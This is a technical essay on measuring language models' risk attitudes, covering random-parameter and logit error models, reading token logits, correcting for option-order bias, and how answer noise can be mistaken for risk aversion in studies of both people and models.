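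*Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) identifies which patterns of choice are compatible with some distribution of expected-utility preferences, including preferences outside the CRRA family. One condition is that an agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. Suppose a third option, added to the sure $8 and the gamble, pays $8 with probability one half, and $4 or $16 with probability one quarter each. This compromise is a coin toss between the other two, so its expected utility is exactly halfway between theirs and it is never the best. An agent that draws r afresh should never pick it, but a logit agent with r = 2 and s = 0.0142 picks it 23% of the time. If a language model often picks the compromise, no distribution of r can explain its answers, and a tremble explains them only if the model also picks plainly dominated options about as often.

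### More than one parameter

When only r is random, each menu has a single cutoff value of r, and the choice probability is the share of the distribution on one side of it. A single cutoff is no longer enough to calculate that probability if a second parameter also varies.

Suppose an agent that multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor δ chooses between $100 today and a 50% chance of $300 in a year. With r = 0 it waits if δ is above 0.67. With r = 0.3 it waits only if δ is above 0.93, and once r passes about 0.37 it takes the $100 however patient it is. The boundary between the two choices is now a curve in r and δ, and the probability of taking the $100 is the probability that the pair falls on the $100 side. A researcher who assumes a bell-shaped distribution for the pair needs two means, two spreads and a correlation, and usually has to compute the choice probabilities by simulation.

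The data may not be enough to estimate all five numbers. An agent that takes the $100 in 70% of calls could have a steady r and fluctuating patience, or the reverse. Menus that pay out immediately isolate the distribution of r, but the correlation can be estimated only from menus where both parameters affect the choice. Apesteguia and Ballester (2024) developed a random-parameter model that covers both risk and time preferences. The same problem arises for lotteries that pay out immediately if the theory of preference has an extra parameter, such as the one for probability distortion in rank-dependent utility.

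Monotonicity also needs more care. If the menu is ordered by r at every value of the other parameter, raising every draw of r without changing the other parameter still can't lower the share of safe choices. But two real agents will rarely differ only in r.

### One agent or a population?

The Danish estimate has a spread of about 0.4 in r. This could arise because participants had different fixed values of r, or because they were all alike and each drew a new r for every choice. The estimation pooled everyone, so the spread combines both kinds of variation, and separating them would require following each person's answers across menus.

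Economists who study populations often use a mixed logit. It draws each person's coefficients once from a population distribution, keeps them fixed across that person's choices, and adds logit noise. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, considered a mixed logit for language models and rejected it. They had three language models choose hotel rooms for a user from 240 menus of two rooms that differed in price, view, floor, club access and other features. They used an ordinary logit to calculate how much each model would pay for each feature.

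They rejected the mixed logit because there was no population of agents. They fitted each language model separately, with its weights and prompt fixed, so each model's answers are all draws from one distribution. They argue that the answers vary because of sampling noise, not stable differences between agents.

They are right about populations, but the coefficients could still vary from call to call, and their data can hardly show whether this happens. They ran the main experiments at temperature zero, where repeated calls vary little, and they say that the random term in their logit represents unobserved variation across menus, not randomness in repeated answers to the same menu. The choice of an ordinary logit is therefore an assumption, though a sensible default when each menu is answered only once in each order.

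Personas make the assumption harder to justify. In a second set of experiments, Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was either a student travelling as cheaply as possible or a business traveller whose company was paying. The table gives each model's willingness to pay for club access, in Hong Kong dollars per night.

| Language model | No persona | Student | Business traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
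| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | no estimate | 92,562 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro always took the cheaper room for the student, so a logit could not estimate its trade-offs in that case. Its figure for the business traveller is not useful as a price, since no room cost more than 3,200 and the calculation divides by the weight on price, which is close to zero when somebody else pays. Still, the same model clearly makes very different trade-offs under different prompts. A company that deploys one language model to thousands of users, each with their own instructions, has something much more like a population, and a mixed logit with one draw per prompt would be a natural way to describe it.

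The researchers assigned those personas and kept each one fixed for a whole set of menus. The harder case is a single fixed prompt under which the language model writes new reasoning in every call. Each chain of reasoning may then act like a persona that the language model generates, which is almost literally what the random-parameter model describes. The distribution of r need not be bell-shaped, though. Suppose 30% of chains lead to r = 0 and 70% to r = 3. The agent then takes the sure payment over the $4-or-$16 gamble in 70% of calls, whether that payment is $6, $7, $8 or $9. Its mean r is 2.1, but it makes none of its choices with that r.

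### How to tell draws from errors

A trembling hand would also produce that flat 70% if the agent prefers the sure payment and answers at random in 60% of calls. A dominance question distinguishes the two explanations. An agent whose only randomness is in r will never turn down a sure $17 for a gamble that pays at most $16, while the trembling agent will do so in 30% of calls.

To separate a drawn r from a Fechner error, we need menus that share an indifference point but differ in how much the choice matters. An agent with r = 1 values a 50-50 chance of $7 or $9.14 at $8, the same as the gamble on $4 or $16. An agent with r = 2 values the $7 or $9.14 gamble at $7.93, so taking it instead of a sure $8 costs the agent 7 cents, compared with $1.60 for the $4 or $16 gamble.

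| Menu | Drawn r, mean 2 and scale 0.25 | Logit, r = 2 and s = 0.0142 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $8, or $4 or $16 | 98% | 90% |
| Sure $8, or $7 or $9.14 | 98% | 52% |
| 50% chance of $8, otherwise $4; or 25% chance of $16, otherwise $4 | 98% | 75% |

All the figures are the share of choices that went to the safer option. The second menu relies on CRRA, because another utility function could give the narrow gamble a different indifference point. The third menu avoids that assumption by giving both options in the original menu the same 50% chance of paying $4 instead, which halves the difference in expected utility but can't change which option is better at any given r. Gul and Pesendorfer's independence condition requires the choice share to stay the same. A share that falls towards 50% is evidence against randomly drawn preferences, unless the agent violates expected utility, as people often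 do when their chances of winning shrink in this way.

None of these menus shows whether the model's reasoning determines the r drawn in each call. A researcher could test this by having the model write fifty short passages on how it will approach gambles, before it sees any payoffs, and then placing each passage before the same menus in twenty fresh calls. Suppose that on one menu the model takes a sure $7 in 70% of calls overall. If the passages fix r, about 35 of them should lead to the $7 in nearly every call and the other 15 in almost none. If the variation instead comes from error in comparing the options, each passage should lead to the $7 in around 14 of its 20 calls.

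Replaying the complete reasoning from an earlier call would not work as well, because the model has usually named an option by the end of it. The answer will then repeat whether the reasoning contained a considered dislike of risk or an arithmetic slip. Of the two, only a dislike of risk should carry over to other menus in the order that r predicts.

A cheaper test is to ask about several menus in one call and check whether the answers fit a single r. An agent with one r that takes a sure $6 over the gamble must also take $7 and $8. If the agent takes these amounts 30%, 70% and 90% of the time, and each answer has its own error or its own draw of r, about 16% of sessions will violate this pattern, but none will if one r governs the whole session. However, the language model can see its earlier answers and may simply stay consistent with them, and asking the questions together moved Claude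 Opus 5's certainty equivalent by more than changing their order did. Consistent answers within a session are therefore weak evidence for a shared r, though frequent violations are good evidence against one.

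## Does reading a model's logits remove the need for an error model?

Every method so far infers preference and noise from choices. If a language model's weights are published, researchers can instead read the token logits that produce each choice. Buchanan and Foster built their study on this approach. Researchers can use the logits to calculate how much noise the random sampling of an answer adds. But they still have to assume how logits relate to preferences, and if the model reasons before answering, the logits at its final answer don't give the choice probability.

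### The softmax rule is a logit model

Suppose a language model must answer with the single token A or B. Write ℓ_i for the token logit of token i and T for the temperature. The standard rule for turning token logits into probabilities, called softmax, is

P(i) = exp(ℓ_i/T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/T),

where the sum runs over every token the model could write. Among the answers that are A or B, the share of A is

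P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)/T)).

This is the logit model, with token logits as the utilities and temperature T as the noise scale. By the same derivation as before, sampling a token is equivalent to adding a Gumbel shock scaled by T to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. In their conference slides *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) call this "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor".

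An economist who studies people sees only their choices and has to guess the shape of the error curve. With a language model, the sampling software makes the curve logistic, and a single run of the model gives the exact gap between the options' logits.

Reading the logits works only if the next token is the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models. Buchanan and Foster reduced this risk by ending the prompt with "I choose Option", so that a label should come next. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used the labels 1 and 2 for moral choices and found that these labels received nearly all the probability in every model tested.

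### Two ways to estimate the risk parameter

Buchanan and Foster described each option as an investment portfolio with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They assumed quadratic utility:

V = μ − βR, where R = μ² + σ²

R is the second moment, or the average squared return, and a larger β means more risk aversion. They chose a utility that is linear in β to avoid the problem that Apesteguia and Ballester found with CRRA. A further assumption connects this utility to the token logits:

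ℓ_i = κV_i + a constant shared by both options in the menu

The number κ converts utility into token logits and must be the same for every menu. Since V is in percentage points of return, the noise scale in those units is s = T/κ.

For an open-weight model, the researcher subtracts one token logit from the other and runs a regression:

ℓ_A − ℓ_B = c + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + residual

Here Δ means option A minus option B, and c is the model's bonus for the option listed first and labelled A. The slopes are θ₁ = κ and θ₂ = −κβ, so β = −θ₂/θ₁. Doubling every token logit would double both slopes and leave β the same. Temperature doesn't appear because the software divides by T only after the model has computed its token logits.

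For a closed model, the researcher fits the sampled choices by maximum likelihood:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(c′ + γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR)))

The slopes are now γ₁ = κ/T and γ₂ = −κβ/T, and c′ is c/T. The ratio −γ₂/γ₁ is again β, because temperature cancels. But the researcher can estimate only κ/T from choices, and has to know T to work out κ. Near temperature zero, the model picks the same option every time, and a range of β values fits equally well. Some sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, which makes the logit formula incorrect, so Buchanan and Foster turned them off and used a temperature of 1.

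If this account is right, changing the temperature should change how noisy the choices are but not which options the model prefers. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports correlations above 0.99 between the average preferences fitted at different temperatures. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found an average rank correlation of at least 0.976 between Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of 15 countries at temperature 1 and its rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored how closely a utility function could fit a model's risky choices, and found no significant difference in scores between temperatures of 0 and 1. Sampling therefore can't have been the main cause of the inconsistencies in those choices.

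### Correcting for the order of the options

To remove the bonus for option A, Buchanan and Foster presented every menu twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. Swapping reverses the difference in utility but not the bonus, so half the difference between the two gaps leaves only the utility part:

corrected gap = ½ × (A-minus-B gap in the original order − A-minus-B gap in the swapped order)

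The next table applies this to two menus, using the gaps implied by the estimates for Qwen 3 14B (κ = 0.632, β = 0.0033 and c = 1.38).

| Safer portfolio | Riskier portfolio | Gap when the safer one is A | Gap when the riskier one is A | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% return, 20% standard deviation | 12% return, 35% standard deviation | 0.74 | 2.02 | −0.64 |
| 6% return, 15% standard deviation | 9% return, 40% standard deviation | 2.45 | 0.32 | 1.07 |

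All four uncorrected gaps are positive, so the model leans towards A whichever portfolio has that label. The corrected gaps show that it prefers the riskier portfolio in the first menu and the safer one in the second.

To get β from these gaps, we need R for each portfolio. In the first menu it is 8² + 20² = 464 for the safer portfolio and 12² + 35² = 1,369 for the riskier one. In the second, the figures are 261 and 1,681. Subtracting the riskier portfolio's return and R from the safer one's gives two equations:

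−4θ₁ − 905θ₂ = −0.64

−3θ₁ − 1,420θ₂ = 1.07

The solution is θ₁ = 0.633 and θ₂ = −0.00209, so β = 0.00209/0.633 = 0.0033. With hundreds of menus, no pair of slopes fits every gap exactly, so the regression finds the pair that minimizes total squared error.

Averaging the choice shares from the two orders is simpler than correcting the gap, but gives a different answer. At temperature 1, the model in the example takes the safer portfolio in the first menu in 68% of calls when it is option A and 12% when it is option B. The average is 40%, while the corrected gap implies 35%. For the second menu, the average is 67%, while the corrected gap implies 74%. Both averages are too close to 50%. Fitting a logit to them gives κ = 0.42 instead of 0.63, which makes the noise scale look about 50% larger. The estimate of β stays at 0.0033 because averaging shrinks both gaps by about a third.

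The same problem arises when language models judge pairs of texts. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaged probabilities generally don't fit the standard logit model of paired comparisons, even when the judge follows that model exactly apart from a constant position effect. *OSCAR* (2026) warns that position bias can be mistaken for a judge's low sensitivity to quality, and that averaging the probabilities may not correct this.

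For the closed models, Buchanan and Foster included the bonus in the fitted formula as a single intercept. This avoids the averaging but treats the bonus as the same on every menu, whereas halving the difference allows it to vary. For Qwen 3 8B it did vary, averaging 0.30 on the menus used for estimation and about −0.99 on menus drawn at random from the same set of portfolios.

### What the twelve models chose

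Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models and five closed ones in June 2026. The two from OpenAI date from 2024. In the main experiment, none of the models reasoned before answering. The menus combined 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For the estimates, the researchers excluded menus in which one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, then selected the menus that best separated the effects of return and risk. The open models answered up to 680 menus, once in each order. The closed models answered 400 menus 20 times in each order, for a total of 16,000 calls per model.

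Some of those calls may have been unnecessary. The paper says that OpenAI's interface does not expose token probabilities, but Sun and Zhang (2025) read GPT-4o's token probabilities through that interface in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

In the table below, the noise scale is 1/κ, in percentage points of return. The fit is R² for the open models (the first seven) and pseudo-R² for the closed ones. Pseudo-R² measures how much better the fitted model predicts choices than a coin flip.

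| Model | β | Noise scale | Fit | Position symmetry | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 3.2 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 10.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 4.0 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 25.9 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
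| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 2.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

All twelve models are risk-averse, and the nearly fourfold spread in β is large in practice. To choose a portfolio with a 35% standard deviation over one with an 8% return and a 20% standard deviation, a model with Qwen 3 8B's β, the lowest, would need an expected return of 10.7%. A model with Ministral 3 8B's β, the highest, would need 22.3%, which is more than any portfolio in the study offered.

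The models differ much more in noise than in risk aversion. Leaving aside position bias, if one portfolio is better by the equivalent of 4 percentage points of return, Gemma 4 picks it 99.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 54% of the time. Ranking the models by how often they take the safer portfolio would therefore partly rank them by noise.

Every model got a perfect score for monotonicity, which in this study means preferring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, not making safer choices as β rises. The test is easy to pass, because the better portfolio only has to get the larger share of the probability after the correction for order. The models were also mostly transitive, meaning that a model that preferred portfolio A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.

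The models did much worse on position symmetry. The researchers offered two identical portfolios and scored each model from 0, if it always picked the same label, to 1, if it picked each label half the time. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, meaning they put more than about 95% of the probability on one label. When the portfolios differed, the bias mattered most near indifference. The open models picked the same label in both orders on none of the menus where one portfolio was plainly better, on 14% of those that traded return against risk, and on 42% of those designed to make the two portfolios equally attractive. Menus near indifference are also the most informative about β, so a study can't avoid position bias by leaving them out.

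Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its token-logit gaps matched the utility differences implied by a chosen β. On new menus, the estimated β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, which is close to risk neutrality, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Both targets fall outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by the paper's standard errors, although the paper says they fall inside. R² was above 0.99 in both cases, and position symmetry rose to about 0.99.

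This is good evidence that developers can set a risk attitude for choices of this kind. It also shows that the estimator finds the right β when token logits are scaled utilities, as training made them here. It doesn't show that the logits were scaled utilities before training.

### Do token logits behave like utilities?

The equivalence between softmax and the logit model holds for any question with a one-token answer, including completing the sentence "The capital of France is", where nobody would say that the model has a preference for Paris. Any two probabilities between 0 and 1 correspond to some gap in token logits, so a single menu can't be evidence against the claim that the gap measures a preference. The claim becomes testable only when the same utility function has to explain the gaps in many menus.

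The simplest test is to offer the model two identical portfolios. Qwen 3 14B's symmetry score of about 0.001 corresponds to a gap of around 7.7 between the logits of the two labels. At the model's κ of 0.632, that gap is equivalent to 12 percentage points of return. If token logits were the utilities of portfolios, the model would value one portfolio 12 points more than an identical one. Correcting for order removes this difference, but only by assuming that a token logit is a utility plus something else.

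Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stricter test, and no model did well on all its parts. Suppose the researcher adds a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two. In a logit model, this shouldn't change the odds between the original portfolios, because those odds depend only on their own utilities. Softmax guarantees this when the token logits are fixed, but adding an option changes the prompt, so the language model computes new token logits for the original two portfolios as well. The scores, where 1 means the odds didn't move, ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

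These scores partly reflect κ, because the same disturbance to utility changes the odds more when κ is large. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama towards the same β but with κ at 1, 2 and 4, the scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50. Gemma 4's score corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's to about 0.16. Dividing by κ converts these shifts to roughly 1.8 and 4.2 percentage points of return. Measured in utility, the irrelevant portfolio disturbed Llama 3.1 8B more, even though that model had the best score of the twelve original models.

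Rewording the question can change the estimate of risk aversion more than switching models does. Presenting the portfolios in a compact list instead of full sentences cut the estimate of β for Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 60, from 0.0091 to 0.00015, while estimates differed by less than a factor of four between the twelve models. Among the seven open models, Llama went from second most risk-averse to least, and Ministral went from most risk-averse to fourth. Gemma 4's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings.

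A regression on token logits also needs assumptions about error. Because the computation is essentially deterministic, the residuals come from misspecification rather than sampling noise. The utility function may have the wrong shape, κ may change between menus, or something besides return and risk may affect the answer. Least squares gives the right β only if these departures from the model are unrelated to the returns and risks on the menu.

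The regression also penalises a miss of a given size equally everywhere. If the true gap is 9 and the fitted gap is 6, the predicted probability is 99.75% instead of 99.99%, which hardly matters. If the true gap is 3 and the fitted gap is 0, the predicted probability is 50% instead of 95%. Maximum likelihood on choices gives much more weight to menus near indifference. The two estimators should agree if the utility function is right, but they can differ if it is wrong. The study used one for open models and the other for closed ones, so some of the differences between those groups may come from the method.

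A high R² is less reassuring than it looks because it depends partly on which menus the researcher uses. When Buchanan and Foster drew menus at random instead of selecting them, R² for the open models fell from 0.89–0.98 to 0.48–0.71, although β changed little. The selected menus had large differences in return or risk, which make it easier for any sensible formula to explain most of the variation. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) recommends checking that a utility function predicts a model's choices well before interpreting the function's curvature. That check should include menus other than those selected to make the estimate precise.

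The closed models' pseudo-R² values also can't distinguish noise from misspecification. Even a correctly specified logit model scores well below 1 if the choices are random enough, so Claude 4.6 Sonnet's 0.43 could reflect either or both.

### When the model reasons before it answers

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, much of the randomness occurs in the reasoning. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the final token, so that token's logits show only how firmly it is settled. Suppose 70% of a model's chains of reasoning favour a sure payment, and the model then picks the payment with probability 99.9%. The other 30% favour the gamble, and the model then picks the payment with probability 0.1%. A researcher who reads the token logits after one chain will conclude that the model is nearly certain to pick whichever option that chain favoured. The model's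 overall probability of picking the payment is 0.7 × 99.9% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 70%.

Averaging the token-logit gaps over many chains of reasoning gives the wrong choice probability here. The gaps are 6.9 and −6.9, and their weighted average of 2.8 implies that the model picks the sure payment 94% of the time. The researcher has to average the probabilities instead, because each run follows only one chain. Combining gaps is appropriate when correcting for option order, because the order effect adds to the gaps.

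Sun and Zhang prove that the average final-token probability equals the choice probability if the model samples every token at temperature 1 without discarding any. At other temperatures the average may be wrong, even if the researcher reads the unscaled probabilities at the end, because temperature also affects the text before the answer. Temperature therefore doesn't cancel out the way it does when the answer is a single token.

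In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between two brands of nappies at 16 prices, 1,000 times at each price. Averaging the model's probabilities estimated price sensitivity as well as counting its choices did, with about a twentieth as many runs. But GPT-4o typically wrote only a few words, such as "I would choose", before naming a brand, so the preceding text had not settled its answer. If that text has already settled the answer, every probability is close to 0 or 1 and the advantage disappears.

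Other studies support this picture of reasoning. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that token probabilities are higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) stopped chains of reasoning at several points, sampled many continuations from each, and tracked how the probability of each answer shifted along the chain. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue that a single chain is not enough to understand a model's decision, because the model could have produced many others.

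Reasoning can also make choices less random and more dependent on the order in which the options are listed. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a game in which each player gains by being unpredictable. In one version, the payoffs gave the model no reason to favour either action. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each action was listed first half the time, so Gemma 4 chose each one exactly 50% of the time overall. Its choices would look random to someone who ignored the order, although every one was predictable from it.

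Buchanan and Foster found something similar when they let four of their open models reason. The estimate of κ rose for all four, nearly fivefold for Llama 3.1 8B, so the final choices looked less noisy. The position effect also grew, even after allowing for the larger κ. For Llama, it rose from the equivalent of 4.5 percentage points of return to 14. The estimate of β fell for Llama and Ministral and rose for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. If the token logits come from one chain per menu, the higher κ reflects how strongly the model favors one answer once a chain is complete, not how often a new chain would lead to the same answer.

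Researchers have to sample many chains of reasoning to estimate a reasoning model's choice probability. If each of 50 chains settles the answer and 70% favour the sure payment, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, the same as for 50 ordinary answers. Researchers then need an error specification for the differences between chains, which might come from a changing attitude to risk or from mistakes in the reasoning. The softmax formula can't be used to tell these two sources apart.

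## When does noise pass for risk aversion?

A language model that answers at random has no attitude to risk, but most standard tests would score it as risk-averse. Its answers average out near the middle of the scale, and on most of these tests an agent that chooses only by average payoff scores closer to the risk-taking end, so a middle score counts as risk-averse.

### Random answers on two tests

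The best-known test is the price list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury used in 2002. In each of its ten rows, the safer gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral agent picks the safer gamble in the first four rows and the riskier one in the other six. An agent that flips a coin in every row makes five safe choices on average. Under CRRA, five safe choices imply an r between 0.15 and 0.41, so this agent appears mildly risk-averse.

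An agent that is only partly random ends up partway there. If it would make n safe choices out of N without error, and it trembles at rate w, the expected number is

n(1 − w/2) + (N − n)·w/2 = n + w(N/2 − n).

With w = 0.4, a risk-neutral agent averages 4.4 safe choices on this list, which makes it look more cautious than it is. An agent with r = 0.8 would make seven safe choices without error but averages 6.2, so it looks less cautious than it is.

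Fechner errors bias the number of safe choices less than trembles do, because they cluster in rows where the gambles are nearly equal, and those rows lie on both sides of the switching point. A risk-neutral logit agent with a noise scale of 50 cents chooses wrongly about 19% of the time but still averages 4.05 safe choices, whereas a trembling agent with the same error rate averages 4.39.

Fitting a model instead of counting choices still leaves a bias if the researcher fixes the noise scale at the wrong value. Suppose a risk-neutral agent with noise scale s = 4 chooses between a sure $8 and a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16. The gamble is worth $2 more on average, so the agent takes the $8 with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38%. If a researcher fits a CRRA logit with s fixed at 1, the model matches that share only when the $8 has 0.5 less expected utility than the gamble, which happens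 at r ≈ 0.4. At that r, the gamble is worth a sure $9.20, although the agent actually values it at $10.

Adding a second menu makes the error worse if s stays fixed at 1. Suppose the researcher also offers a sure $12 against the same gamble, and the agent takes the $12 in 62% of calls. The estimate of r then rises to about 0.63, whereas estimating s as well recovers the true values, r = 0 and s = 4. The agent's choices are noisier than s = 1 allows, and under CRRA a higher r shrinks the utility gaps, which brings the predicted choice shares closer to the noisy ones observed. Balanced menus therefore don't help much unless the researcher also estimates s.

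### Ability and caution in people

Several studies have found that people who score lower on cognitive tests are more risk-averse. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) suspected that these people simply make more errors, and that the tests used to measure risk attitudes made those errors look like risk aversion.

To find out, they gave a random sample of Danish adults two price lists about a year apart. Each had ten rows, and every gamble was a 50-50 chance of two amounts. In the first list, the safer gamble paid 30 or 50 kroner, and the riskier one paid 5 kroner or an amount that rose from 60 to 220. A risk-neutral person would make only two safe choices. The second list used different amounts, and a risk-neutral person would make five. For someone moderately risk-averse, the two lists lie on opposite sides of the middle:

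| Agent | Safe choices, first list | Safe choices, second list |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3, no errors | 3 | 7 |
| r = 0.3, trembles at 20% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Coin-flipper | 5 | 5 |

Errors should therefore make people look more cautious on the first list and less cautious on the second. If ability were really linked to risk aversion, the number of safe choices would shift in the same direction on both lists.

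Andersson and colleagues measured ability with a 20-question test in which people complete patterns of symbols. The correlation between test score and safe choices was −0.073 among 1,756 people on the first list and +0.114 among 1,142 people on the second. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the signs were still opposite among the 905 people who appeared in both samples. A test score one standard deviation higher went with about 0.14 fewer safe choices on the first list and 0.14 to 0.2 more on the second. These effects are small, but the change of sign is hard to explain by preferences.

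A follow-up paper, *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2018), fitted a random-parameter model with a tremble to the same choices. The table shows how much the estimate of r changes with each extra correct answer on the ability test.

| Choices used | Same noise for everyone | Noise depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| First list | −0.0148 | −0.0130 |
| Second list | 0.0011 | 0.0016 |
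| Both lists | −0.0088 | −0.0065 |

Only the two estimates from the first list are significant at the 5% level. Letting noise vary by person barely changed them, so a better error model could not compensate for a lopsided list. Adding the second list shrank the estimate more.

They conclude that ability is associated with fewer errors rather than with a different attitude to risk. The evidence about errors is strong. In the pooled data, each extra correct answer lowered the chance of a careless wrong choice by about 0.9 percentage points. The evidence that attitudes don't differ is weaker, because the 95% interval for the last estimate, about −0.015 to 0.002, still includes an effect as large as the one from the first list alone. Not every link to r faded once noise could vary. More agreeable people were more risk-averse, and that coefficient hardly changed.

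### Comparing language models

Language models also differ in their error rates, so comparing them by size or capability can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a small model and a large one both have r = 0.3, but the small one picks at random 50% of the time and the large one 5%. On the first Danish list they would average 4.0 and 3.1 safe choices, and a researcher might report that scale makes models less risk averse. On the second they would average 6.0 and 6.9, which suggests that scale makes models more risk averse. Position bias has the same effect. If the researcher averages over both orders of the options, a model that always picks the first one makes five safe choices out of ten on any such list.

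Training can also change how erratic a model is. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, the best-fitting utility function predicted 70% of the choices made by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 94% of those made by the instruction-tuned version. A difference in average caution between two such versions could come from the training's effect on noise.

The distinction matters to a developer. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer removes most of the apparent caution if it comes from symmetric trembles, but gives an even more cautious answer than asking once if the model really prefers safe options.

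In the largest comparison so far, *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tests of risk attitude, asking each question 100 times. Models with better safety ratings tended to be more risk-averse, but the safety ranking explained less than a tenth of the variation in the risk ranking on the two tests for which the main text reports this figure. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng then fine-tuned five models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Across those five, a 10% rise in the score on ethical questions went with a fall of 2% to 8% in risk appetite.

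Their method doesn't separate noise from attitude. They report the standard deviation of each model's answers, but they measure risk attitude by the average answer, with no error model. The next table shows why that matters, using three of their tests and Mistral 7B, the model that changed most. In the first test, the model decides how much of $10 to stake on a bet. In the second, it picks one of six gambles, numbered from safest to riskiest. In the third, it divides money between a share fund and a bond on a scale from 0 to 10.

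| Test | Risk-neutral answer | Average of random answers | r implied by that average | Mistral before training | Mistral after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake on a bet | 10 | 5 | 0.14 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice of six gambles | 5 or 6 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Shares or bonds | 10 | 5 | 3 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

A model that answered at random would look risk-averse on all three, though to very different degrees. Before training, Mistral's averages were all close to the random ones. Its answers on the share fund had a standard deviation of 1.5, about half of what random whole numbers from 0 to 10 would give, so it wasn't just guessing. But if a large part of its answers were noise, the rest could be much riskier than the average. For example, if 80% of its stakes were random, the other 20% would have to average $8.25 to produce the observed average.

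After training, all three averages fell well below the random level. Noise centred on the middle of the scale can't push a bold agent's average below that level, so the training must have changed the answers systematically, and that part of the finding still holds.

It is less clear whether the change is risk aversion. When Ouyang and colleagues told the original Mistral to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, it staked $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78 on average. The trained version staked nothing under all three instructions. On the share fund, its scores were 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61, so it invested slightly more when told to be risk-averse than when told to be risk-neutral. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion that prompts can't easily override. It could equally be a default answer, given without weighing the gamble. A bet that cannot lose would distinguish the two explanations,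 because even an extremely risk-averse agent should stake the full $10 on it.

Another possible explanation is that training changed how Mistral interpreted the bet's ambiguous wording. The model has a 67% chance of losing its stake. Otherwise, in the prompt's words, it will "win two and a half times the amount". If that means profit, each dollar staked earns 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would stake everything. The same agent would stake nothing if it means the total payout, because each dollar would then lose 17.5 cents on average.

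The estimate of 2% to 8% also rests on only five changes in ethics score, one for each model. Each model answered 500 times, which makes its average precise but does not add to the number of changes. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on ethical questions, hardly changed on either measure, while Mistral changed a great deal on both.

### When there is almost no noise

A model with no noise never looks cautious by accident, but its choices only narrow r to a range. Suppose a model computes expected values and always takes the $4-or-$16 gamble over a sure $9, and always takes a sure $11 over the gamble. Its certainty equivalent is between $9 and $11, so its r is between about −0.56 and 0.5. Any r in between fits the choices perfectly if s is small enough.

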